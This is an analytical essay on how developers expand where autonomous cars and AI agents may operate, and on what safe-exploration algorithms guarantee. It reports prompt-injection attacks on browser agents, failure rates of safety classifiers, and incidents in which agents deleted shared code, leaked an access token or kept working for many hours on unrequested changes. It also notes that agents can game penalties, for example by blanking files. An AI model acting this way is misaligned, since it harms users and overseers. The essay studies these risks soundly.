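Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a safety monitor on board. It started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. On December 2, 2026, it announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include supervised rides and earlier testing. Waymo, which has expanded in steps, took ten years to reach its first 10 million miles. Tesla's fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida, where rules are looser than in other states. Tesla plans to start using the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering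 wheel or pedals, in Miami on December 10.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports 24 crashes in nearly 2 million fully driverless miles through September 2026, or about one every 80,000 miles. There were three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The count includes minor collisions, and the monthly numbers are too small to establish a trend. A remote operator was driving in five robotaxi crashes, including some from the period with safety monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself.

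A robotaxi has no driver to take two-thirds of the blame, so Tesla should expect to be held responsible for more of the harm. Tesla keeps its robotaxis within defined service areas, while owners can use supervised FSD far more widely. The model of the developer's decision would predict this difference, although state rules and the need for remote operators could also explain it.

### Was data a reason to leave the roads open?

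Tesla has given data collection as a reason for not restricting where drivers can use Autopilot. In its August 2025 motion to overturn the Benavides verdict, Tesla argued that geofencing would have made it harder to improve safety later "by limiting Autopilot data gathering to a handful of already-approved roads". This is unusually direct evidence of this incentive because it comes from a developer's own court filing.

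But Tesla's lawyers wrote this six years after the crash, to persuade a judge that the design was reasonable. They also argued that geofencing would have reduced drivers' control over their own cars and taken away a safety feature on other roads, that Autopilot followed lane markings rather than maps, and that nearly all other carmakers had made the same choice. The motion doesn't show which of these reasons mattered to Tesla's managers at the time. A memo from then would be better evidence, but none seems to have become public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Musk has admitted that customers provide the data Tesla uses to improve Autopilot. This confirms that the data is valuable to Tesla, but not that its value determined where Autopilot could operate.

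Tesla could have restricted where Autopilot worked. The software could identify the type of road, and a plaintiffs' expert testified that Tesla had the technology to block Autopilot on Card Sound Road. A company would have had reason to leave out this restriction whether it wanted data from more roads or only wanted to sell a more useful car. Dozens of other models also lacked geofencing in 2019, though no other carmaker was learning from customers on Tesla's scale. So a carmaker doesn't need a strong interest in data to leave its system unrestricted.

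The plaintiffs made the strongest version of the claim, alleging that Tesla deliberately avoided fixing known problems until 2023 so that its cars could collect more data and eventually increase its profits. Judge Bloom ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit". She had to view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favor at that stage, so her ruling was not a finding that Tesla had done so. The jury's award of punitive damages doesn't establish this either, because the jury also heard about Tesla's marketing and its handling of the crash data. In another Autopilot case, a Florida appeals court ruled in February 2025 that the evidence did not support punitive damages, and described Autopilot as "state-of-the-art".

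The wish to sell cars could explain the choice even if Tesla had no interest in the data. McGee testified that he bought the car because he thought its driving features would help with the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. If Autopilot had not worked on roads like Card Sound Road, it would have been less useful to him. Musk's pay package, which shareholders approved in November 2025, has since made the incentive to sell driver assistance explicit, with targets of 10 million active FSD subscriptions and 1 million robotaxis. The package can't explain what Tesla did in 2016, but it gives Musk a personal reason to keep the system widely available now.

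Tesla's managers may also have believed that Autopilot saves lives. Musk once claimed that about half a million people would have been saved if every car had it. By Tesla's 2026 figures, cars using supervised FSD have one major collision every 5.3 million miles, while the average US driver has one every 660,000 miles. This would make supervised FSD about eight times safer.

Critics object that Tesla compares its crashes with national data that are counted differently, and that FSD is used mostly on highways, where crashes are less common. The difference in roads probably explains only a small part of the eightfold gap. If crashes were five times as common per mile in cities, and 60 percent of all driving but only 37 percent of FSD driving were in cities, that difference would make FSD look about 1.4 times safer. The rest would have to come from how Tesla counts crashes, differences between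 the cars and drivers, or a real benefit.

Motorhead reports that the city share of FSD miles rose from 36 percent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 percent in October 2026, and that crashes grew faster than miles. Counting both Autopilot and FSD, city crashes in which airbags deployed rose 186 percent from a year earlier, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026, and highway crashes of this kind rose 160 percent, to 536.

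Tesla's figures also measure the car and its driver together. They leave out collisions that an attentive driver prevented, so they don't measure how safely the car would drive alone or while its driver is looking for a phone. But managers who trusted the eightfold figure would have a reason to leave the system available on every road even if the cars collected no data.

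## How the permitted use of AI agents widens

Tesla's software could distinguish between types of road, so Tesla could have limited its use to certain types. The developer of a general agent has no comparable way to classify the conditions the agent works in, because they depend on the tools, files and accounts that each user connects.

In Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic released in January 2026, the user picks a folder in which Claude can read, edit and create files, and can add connectors that link it to other services. With a browser extension, Claude can also work on websites where the user is already logged in. According to Anthropic's *Cowork*, Claude can't read or edit anything the user hasn't given it access to. The user therefore decides what Claude can access, and Anthropic can't know in advance what that will be. With 20 possible connections, users could create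 more than a million combinations. Some risks come only from a combination. For example, if an agent can both read web pages and send email, an untrusted page could trick it into forwarding private messages.

Some safeguards also depend on the user's settings. When Cowork approves actions automatically, it first checks them for safety. But according to Anthropic's help pages, Cowork skips this check for connector tools the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks them as destructive.

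Developers can widen an agent's use by admitting more people, supporting more tools or changing a default, and users can do so by connecting new accounts, turning off checks or trying a new task. Users moved first with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. VentureBeat quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, who had seen people use it to cancel subscriptions, recover wedding photos from a hard drive and control an oven. Anthropic then built Cowork to make this kind of work easier for people who don't program.

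### Previews released to learn from users

Developers often release a new agent as a *research preview*, meaning an early version they describe as unfinished. OpenAI did this in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that uses its own web browser for tasks such as ordering groceries. OpenAI limited access to US subscribers on the Pro plan, and *Introducing Operator* (2025) said the preview "allows us to learn from our users and the broader ecosystem". OpenAI could also train on Operator sessions unless the user opted out.

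OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives a safety reason for the preview. OpenAI had told outside testers to avoid causing real harm, so they sometimes used mock websites and emails. The company acknowledged that their findings might miss the worst real-world risks, and it limited the release so it could monitor real use closely.

On 100 tasks like those OpenAI expected from users, the model without safeguards made 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users to confirm important actions cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. If that reduction applies equally to the serious errors, about one task in 200 would still go seriously wrong. OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks. In a test, it refused 94 percent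 of the time.

In March 2025, OpenAI let selected developers use the model behind Operator outside the browser, again as a preview "to gather feedback and refine its safety and reliability". It warned that the model might make more mistakes in these less familiar settings and reported a score of only 38.1 percent on OSWorld, a test of general computer use. So OpenAI knowingly extended use to conditions where the model was unreliable, and one stated purpose was to learn from that use. It recommended human oversight and provided software for running the agent in isolation. OpenAI later moved Operator to a newer model with extra training on when to confirm or refuse, and in July 2025 it made the agent part of ChatGPT.

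Anthropic began more narrowly in August 2025, offering its browser agent to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. It blocked the agent from financial, adult and pirated-content sites, and asked for testers whose setups weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Its main concern was *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to redirect the agent. In one test, a fake security message led Claude to delete a user's emails. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that such attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. "Internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse", the company wrote. It planned to use what it learned from the pilot to improve its attack detectors and models.

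Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025. On a new test, its best combination of model and safeguards let 1.4 percent of attacks through, which Anthropic said was still a meaningful risk. Every paid plan had access by August 2026, when Anthropic moved the extension to general release. From that release, the agent by default approved its own actions after an automatic check. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that in the latest test, with all safeguards on, no attacks succeeded against two of its newest models and 0.3 percent succeeded against a third.

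The later test also shows how much the November figure of 1.4 percent depended on the attacks Anthropic knew about. Against stronger attacks from professional testers, the November model, Opus 4.5, failed 16.7 percent of the time with the best safeguards available that month. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but Max subscribers were less well protected than the 1.4 percent figure suggested. Wider use has helped Anthropic find new attacks, and the company adds those it detects in real use to the collection it trains against.

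Cowork's preview expanded much faster. It was at first only for Max subscribers, but by January 23 Anthropic had also opened it to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans. A few weeks are enough to learn which tasks people try, but not to find faults that take months to appear. Anthropic said it was releasing the agent early "because we want to learn what people use it for", and encouraged users "to try things you don't expect to work". This comes close to inviting people to use the agent outside tested conditions. The announcement warned that Claude could delete files if it misread an instruction, but gave no failure rates.

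The companies therefore all gave data collection as a reason for these previews, but they wanted to learn different things. For the browser agents, they emphasized attacks and mistakes. For Cowork, Anthropic mainly wanted to know what customers would do with the product, which is closer to market research. None of the announcements shows that the company would have withheld the product if it could not collect data.

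### From approving each action to approving none

Coding agents have usually asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of this approval step changes with experience. It drew on interactive Claude Code sessions and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built with Claude, from late 2025 to early 2026.

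People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

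That may be right, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption comes only after the agent has started to act, so it can stop a long rewrite but can't take back an email that has been sent. The most experienced users in the sample were also far from typical. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February study had averaged about five a day.

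The study covers one company's models, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions by customers' agents. Claude classified 73 percent of those actions as involving a person in some way, but manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled actions this way when no person was involved. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in this sample.

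In these sessions, users chose to give up manual approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, replaces the user's approval, though users can switch back. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that manual approval had become a habit. Users approved 97 percent of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

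Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

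Other evidence suggests that approvals offer limited protection. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who felt more burdened by monitoring and interruptions agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its setting suggests. The new default therefore removed less human oversight than it appears to have.

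Careful reviewers may still lose something. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the default doesn't require it. The classifier does have rules against releasing changes to live systems without authorization, so it enforces this advice more fully than Tesla's software enforced Tesla's manual.

Data looks like a by-product of the change. Anthropic's stated reasons were safety, fewer interruptions and longer autonomous work. A data motive is still plausible, since Anthropic may train on Pro and Max sessions unless the user opts out. But Team plans, which it sells to businesses, got the new default at the same time. Auto mode also deprives Anthropic of the user's verdict on each action, although these verdicts contain little information because users approve 97 percent of actions.

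### Tasks that run for days

When users stop approving each step, an agent can work longer. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Turn length didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so the company thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed to the increase.

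Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. That success rate is a weak reason to leave an agent unattended. Anthropic acknowledges that the length of a turn and the difficulty of a task aren't directly comparable.

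Developers learn little about how an agent will do on long tasks by testing it on short ones. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance each hour of making a mistake it can't recover from. It will finish 98 percent of one-hour tasks but only about 48 percent of 36-hour tasks. Testing long tasks is also expensive, since running a 36-hour task 1,000 times takes up to 36,000 hours of computing. If customers run the tasks instead, they pay for the computing and the developer still gets the results.

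Cursor released agents for such tasks in February 2026, as a preview for its Ultra, Teams and Enterprise plans. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* explains that a slightly wrong assumption early in a large task can ruin the final result, so the agent proposes a plan and waits for approval before it starts. The company had already run hundreds of agents on a single project for its own research, to see "how far we can push the frontier of agentic coding" (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Fortune (2026) reported in January that one such project, a web browser, was buggy, incomplete and not ready for business use.

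Cursor's *Long-running Agents in Research Preview* reports that the February product completed work too hard for regular agents and left fewer obvious follow-ups. Early testers had used it for tasks lasting 25 to 36 hours. In *Share your experience with Long-running Agents*, Cursor asked customers how long their agents ran and whether they used the resulting code unchanged.

Several customers replied that the agents didn't stop when they should have. One got seven hours of useful work, then more than 30 hours of code reorganization that nobody had asked for. Another stopped an agent after 30 hours because it kept improving its own tools. A third agent made 99 sets of changes in three hours, 96 of them for unusual web addresses, and the feature still didn't fully work. People with problems may be more likely to post, so these replies don't show how common such failures are. Still, a one-hour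 test could easily miss this kind of fault.

Cursor offered the longer tasks, and customers chose which ones to leave running. It told them that their feedback "directly shapes what we work on next", so learning from customers was a stated reason for the offer. Cursor may also have wanted records of their sessions to train its own model, Composer. But some of these customers were using OpenAI's Codex 5.3, and records of a different model's work would have been less useful for training Composer.

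### Use inside the developer's own company

A developer can also use an agent for its own work before any customer has it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines *internal deployment* as making a system available only to the organization that develops it. Anthropic employees used early versions of the browser agent to manage calendars and expense reports before the first outside testers got it.

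Internal use produces unusually complete records of an agent's work. Anthropic can't reliably connect the separate requests that customers' software sends through its API, so it often sees single actions rather than whole tasks. When its own employees use an agent, it can follow a session from start to finish, see which systems the agent changed and ask whether the result was what the employee wanted. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

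Anthropic built auto mode partly from such records. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents in which agents deleted shared copies of code, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. To test auto mode's classifier, the company used 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and 52 dangerous ones. The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of the dangerous ones. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The sample was small because Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session before Anthropic could record and label it.

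This kind of data is valuable for safety, and the company bears much of the harm that produces it. Auto mode once stopped an agent from shutting down processes in a way that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic would have borne almost all of that loss, so *s* would have been close to 1 in the model of the developer's decision. The value of *s* can be much lower when an internal agent reaches customers' data or outside services, as happened when OpenAI's research agents posted ChatGPT users' images online.

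The developer chooses to expand the agent's permitted use, though individual employees decide what to try. Anthropic documents how it used the data but doesn't say that it let employees use the agent in order to collect it. Getting more work done would be reason enough, so the data could be a further motive or only a by-product.

Laws often don't cover companies' internal use of AI because lawmakers wrote them for products that companies release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines laws and proposals as of January 2026. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but it also covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, so the boundary between exempt testing and covered internal use is unclear. A proposed US federal law would define deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. California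 and New York require large developers to assess risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word.

Stix and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about the wording of the law. They reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that most could be interpreted to cover more than public release. But regulators would still have to find out which systems a company uses, and internal systems usually don't generate the complaints, news coverage and outside research that public products do.

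Kwon and Casper point out that the same session of internal use can be both ordinary work and part of developing the next system. This makes internal use valuable for training but also hard to regulate. A broad rule could burden researchers who are only trying out a model, while a narrow one could let a company classify its daily use of an agent to run its servers as research.

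## What safe exploration theory guarantees, and what it assumes

In most of the cases so far, developers let a system act in new conditions and then found out how much harm it did. Researchers who study *safe exploration* try to keep harm under a fixed limit while the system is learning, and they have proved that some algorithms can do this with high probability. But the proofs rest on assumptions that fit a drone or a small robot much better than an agent with access to someone's email and files.

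### A limit that holds during learning

Much of this research describes learning as a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step, the system observes a state s, such as a robot's position or the contents of a code repository, and takes an action a. The state then changes, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Each step brings a reward r(s, a) for useful work and a cost c(s, a) for harm. A task from start to finish is an *episode*, and the aim is to

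maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its average total reward per episode, C(π) is its average total cost per episode, and d is the limit on that cost.

A training method can meet this condition by ending with a safe policy, even if earlier versions did a lot of harm. Safe exploration is stricter. As Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the system must stay within the limit in every episode n, with whatever policy πₙ it has at the time:

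C(πₙ) ≤ d for n = 0, 1, 2, …

A car that learns to stop at red lights after running 200 of them could meet the first condition but not the second.

In the earlier model of the developer's decision, valuable enough data could make any amount of harm worthwhile for the developer, whereas here no reward makes up for exceeding the limit d. But the theory doesn't determine what d should be, and a developer that sets the limit itself and bears only part of the harm has a reason to set it too high.

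The limit also applies to an average. Suppose a coding agent has a cost of 1 in any session where it destroys a customer's data, and the limit d is 0.001. The agent can then destroy data in one session in 1,000 without exceeding it. With a million sessions a day, 1,000 customers could lose data daily, and the algorithm would still have "zero violations" in the technical sense.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, object that a limit on total danger lets safe steps make up for a dangerous one. For example, a robot's danger scores over ten steps might be limited to a total of 5, or 0.5 per step on average. If nine steps score 0.4 each and one scores 1.0, the total is only 4.6, although the robot may have hit someone in the step that scored 1.0. Xiong and colleagues instead add up only the amounts by which individual steps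 exceed a per-step limit, so a low score at one step can't offset a high score at another.

### Certifying nearby points

SafeOpt, an early and widely used algorithm, handles a simpler problem in which each choice has an immediate result and doesn't affect the results of later choices. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues designed it for tasks such as choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern can be painful (*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, 2015).

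Let f(x) measure how well a setting x works, and let h be the lowest acceptable value. SafeOpt needs at least one setting that is safe to begin with. It also needs a number L that limits how steeply f can rise or fall between settings. After testing x, it can certify an untested setting x′ as safe if

f(x) − L · |x′ − x| ≥ h

So even if f falls as steeply as it can between x and x′, the result at x′ will still be acceptable.

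The margin at x is f(x) − h. If L is 2, each test certifies settings up to half the margin away from x. The table shows an invented example that starts from a safe setting at 0.

| Setting tested | Margin found | Extra distance certified | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the margin at 0.9 is zero, exploration ends there. Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses the lowest plausible value of f rather than the measured one. With a possible error of 0.1, the first test would certify settings only up to 0.45. SafeOpt estimates these errors with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty range for every setting. At each step, SafeOpt tests the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might extend the certified region.

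Suppose that settings between 0.9 and 1.2 are unsafe, while those from 1.2 to 2 are safe and work far better. SafeOpt will never reach the better settings. If L is correct, no test on the near side of the unsafe range can certify 1.2, because it would also certify the unsafe settings just before it, which are closer. Sui and colleagues conclude that a safe algorithm can't hope to find the best setting overall, only the best one it can reach from its starting points. If several parameters can be adjusted at once, there may be a safe way around the unsafe range. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) describes an algorithm that avoids the problem, but it needs stronger assumptions about the safe starting points.

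A developer can face a similar gap. Its coding agent might work well on hobby projects and on carefully tested banking software, but fail on the poorly tested business software in between. The developer then can't certify the agent for banks based on its success on hobby projects, however many it completes. If banks would pay well or provide valuable data, the developer has a reason to offer them the agent anyway.

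The guarantee also fails if f is steeper than L anywhere in the region. Suppose the margin at 0.5 is 0.6, as in the table. If f then falls with a slope of 6, the margin reaches zero at 0.6, but SafeOpt certifies settings up to 0.8. A test at 0.7 would have a margin of −0.6, and no earlier test would have shown the steeper slope.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data, so nobody was at risk. One test used movie ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. Starting from a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The fourth recommendation from a standard algorithm without the safety rule was a movie below the threshold. The other test used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt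 explored much of the region it could safely reach, while the standard algorithm soon chose unsafe stimulations.

Engineers rarely know the numbers that the proof requires. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of had replaced the proper uncertainty ranges with rules of thumb, which invalidates the guarantee. The proper ranges depend on a measure of how complicated f is, which reasonable prior knowledge seldom provides. The paper offers a version of the algorithm that doesn't need this measure for safety, but it still needs a correct bound on f's slope.

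### Starting from a safe baseline

A robot or coding agent takes many actions in a row, so an algorithm has to certify whole policies rather than single settings. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) does this with a framework called SWEET. It starts with a *safe baseline policy*, a known way of acting that already meets the limit and that the system can fall back on. The baseline's average cost must be at most d − κ, where d is the limit and κ is a margin that the developer knows in advance.

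SWEET first explores without any reward, only to learn how the environment responds. As data comes in, it updates a model of the environment and uses it to calculate an estimated cost Ĉ(π) for each policy, along with the largest possible error in that estimate, U(π). In the simplest version, the system may use any policy for which

Ĉ(π) + U(π) ≤ d

These policies stay within the limit even if the estimate is as wrong as it could be. The system uses only the baseline until the model can predict the baseline's cost accurately enough.

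For example, let costs run from 0 to 1, with d = 0.10 and κ = 0.04, so the baseline costs at most 0.06. The system uses the baseline until the baseline's estimated cost plus the possible error falls below 0.08, halfway between 0.06 and the limit of 0.10. Suppose another policy then has an estimated cost of 0.05 and a possible error of 0.07. The sum is 0.12, which is over the limit, so the system can't try that policy yet. When more data has reduced the possible error to 0.04, the sum is 0.09 and the policy qualifies. Among the policies that qualify, SWEET picks the one with the largest possible error, because it can learn the most from that one.

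Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode of this exploration stays within the limit. The data is also enough to plan a nearly optimal safe policy for any reward chosen later. Up to constant factors, the number of episodes needed matches or improves on the best results for exploration without a safety limit. So a developer can't assume that learning requires exceeding the limit, at least in environments simple enough for the theorem.

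The constant factors can be large, though. Let ε be how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. Without a limit, the required number of episodes grows in proportion to 1/ε². With a limit during exploration only, it grows in proportion to

(1/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where Δ is the gap between d and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. More accuracy raises both requirements at the same rate. But in the example Δ can't exceed 0.10, so 1/Δ² is at least 100. Both formulas are upper bounds, and actual exploration may need much less data. Still, the title's "nearly no additional" samples is a statement about how the requirement grows, and a strict limit could make learning considerably slower.

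### Why safe learning needs a safe start

Huang and colleagues point out that it is "impossible to ensure zero constraint violation" if the system begins with no information. If a control panel has two unlabeled switches and one of them wipes a server, the first press has a 50 percent chance of wiping it, and no algorithm can lower that chance. Someone has to provide outside information, such as a label, a manual or advice from a colleague who has used the panel before.

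Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) need to know only one safe way to control the system, but write in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* that learning can't safely begin without it. Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without assumptions about f, the unknown function. Xiong and colleagues do without known safe actions, and accept that the system will sometimes enter unsafe states. Their algorithm begins by treating every action as safe and learns from the violations. The bound on total violations grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps allow about twice as many violations. The bound on the average rate of violations therefore falls over time, but people may be harmed while the system learns.

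The outside information can come from a cautious solution that engineers already use, as in cellular networks, from an expert the system can copy, or from a baseline that developers train on old records or in a simulator. For an AI product, the natural starting point is the set of conditions in which it has already been validated. Safe exploration can help a developer expand that set, but the developer has to establish the initial set some other way.

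This weakens a common argument for early release, that a developer can't know how a product will behave in a new setting until customers try it there. If so, the developer also has no basis for claiming that the trial will be safe.

### Handing over before the budget runs out

SWEET's strongest results apply to environments with a simple mathematical structure. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm designed to also work for robots with continuous movements. SOOPER can switch to a conservative fallback policy in the middle of an episode.

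Before each action, SOOPER estimates the worst-case cost of taking the action and following the conservative policy from then on. It adds this to the cost so far, and takes the action only if

cost so far + worst-case future cost < d

Suppose the budget d is 10. If the robot has used 4 and the worst-case future cost is 5, the total is 9 and it goes ahead. Later it has used 6 and the next action has a worst-case future cost of 4.5. The total is 10.5, so the conservative policy takes over. (The full formula also gives less weight to later costs.)

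The rule has to look ahead because harm can become unavoidable before it occurs. A car traveling at 60 miles per hour one meter from a wall can't avoid crashing, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) likewise explains that a system can't stay safe simply by stopping right before an unsafe state.

SOOPER trains its new policy inside a learned model of the environment, where mistakes do no harm. If a simulated run reaches a point where the conservative policy would take over, the run ends, and the new policy gets credit only for a cautious estimate of the reward the conservative policy would have earned from there. Training therefore favors safe routes that do better than the conservative policy's. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations improves the model, and a more accurate model lets the system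 try more actions on the real robot.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the physics differed from the conditions where the conservative policy had trained. On all five, it stayed within the safety limit throughout learning and performed at least as well as the other algorithms that stayed within the limit. It did the same on a balancing task with only camera images as input, and on a navigation task where the conservative policy was trained on 2 million recorded steps.

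They then tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. The conservative policy came from a simulator. On average over five runs, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning on the real car and afterward earned roughly twice as much reward as the conservative policy.

The race car results are good evidence that the method can work outside simulation, but they don't confirm the guarantee. The proof assumes known bounds on how sharply the car's behavior and costs can change, and a conservative policy that is at least as cautious as the best safe policy from every state. It also assumes that the real environment lies within the model's range of uncertainty. In the experiments, this range was based on how much the predictions of a group of neural networks differed. Five runs on one course are far too few to detect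 a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

### A small test on a language model

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to training language models. Its method trains a model to be more helpful while keeping its average harmlessness above a threshold. To find out which changes help, the method makes small random changes to the model, and evaluators compare the replies. The altered versions must also meet the threshold, because they talk to evaluators too. The method cautiously estimates how far the model's harmlessness is above the threshold and limits each update so that it can't use up more than half of that margin.

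In three runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, the average helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, and no version of the model fell below the harmlessness threshold. A more conventional method, which corrects violations after they occur, reached 2.94, but 43.5 percent of the versions it produced during training were below the threshold. The safer method achieved about two-thirds of the conventional method's improvement in helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone, harmlessness fell far below the threshold.

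The test was much simpler than training a commercial model. Chen and colleagues adjusted only eight numbers in the model and used simulated evaluators. Each round required 256 judgments on each of 1,024 replies and 512 on each of 512 pairs of replies. A run of 300 rounds therefore took about 157 million judgments, which would be impractical with paid raters. Halving the acceptable error also multiplies the leading term in their bound on the number of judgments by 256.

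Even if the method worked at full scale, the threshold would apply to average harmlessness, so a model could meet it while giving dangerous answers to a small share of prompts. An agent that acts on a customer's files and accounts raises further problems.

### Checking the assumptions against a deployed agent

The algorithm needs a cost it can measure. A coding agent's developer can count deleted files or failed commands as they happen, but not security holes that nobody has found. Under SOOPER's rule, unseen harm makes the recorded total cost too low, so the system appears to have more of its budget left and takes more risks. Users' reactions wouldn't fix this, because a user may thank an agent for a job it failed to do.

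A developer can also measure the wrong thing. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that systems can game badly specified constraints. An agent penalized for deleting files, for example, might instead replace their contents with blank text.

SafeOpt also assumes that a small change in conditions makes only a small difference to safety. For a stimulator or a flight controller, engineers can often estimate how large that difference might be. Nobody has a comparable measure of distance between tasks for a language agent. "Delete the test records" could clear out some practice data, while the nearly identical "delete the latest records" could remove this morning's patient records. Switching a connector from read-only to write access changes only one setting, but it can turn a harmless mistake into a permanent one. If the bound on how sharply safety can change were large enough to allow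 for such abrupt changes, SafeOpt could certify almost nothing as safe.

Before a task starts, refusing is often a safe fallback for a language agent, since an agent that does nothing can't delete anything. But a refusal can do harm if someone urgently needs medical information or has no other way to get help. Refusal is also of little use as a baseline for learning, because an agent that always refuses never finds out how its actions would turn out.

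Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. An agent that stops while moving a hospital's records to a new database may leave some patients' records in the old system and others in the new one. A car that stops on the road may still need help. This had happened before most of the Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving. A developer that relies on stopping therefore needs to test what happens after the agent stops, including who takes over and how much they know about the unfinished work.

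Asking a person for help is a more promising fallback. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and must avoid irreparable harm. They prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, and advice about one situation applies to similar ones, the agent can gradually ask less often, and its total risk approaches the mentor's.

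This result assumes a good mentor instead of a safe starting policy. If a mentor approves most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, an agent that learns to match the mentor will be dangerous too. The agent also has to recognize when a situation is unfamiliar enough to ask about, which is hard if two tasks look alike but have very different consequences.

These proofs generally assume that the environment works the same way throughout learning. SWEET and SOOPER combine data from all earlier episodes, which makes sense only if the oldest data still describe the environment accurately. An agent's environment changes as websites alter their pages, companies update their software and attackers find new ways to hide instructions. The agent changes too, and if it is updated at Cursor's pace, a certificate issued one day may not apply to the version in use the next. Conditions can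 also change during a task. *Physical AI* notes that a plan can be valid when a robot makes it but not when the robot carries it out, and recommends checking each action as well as training safely.

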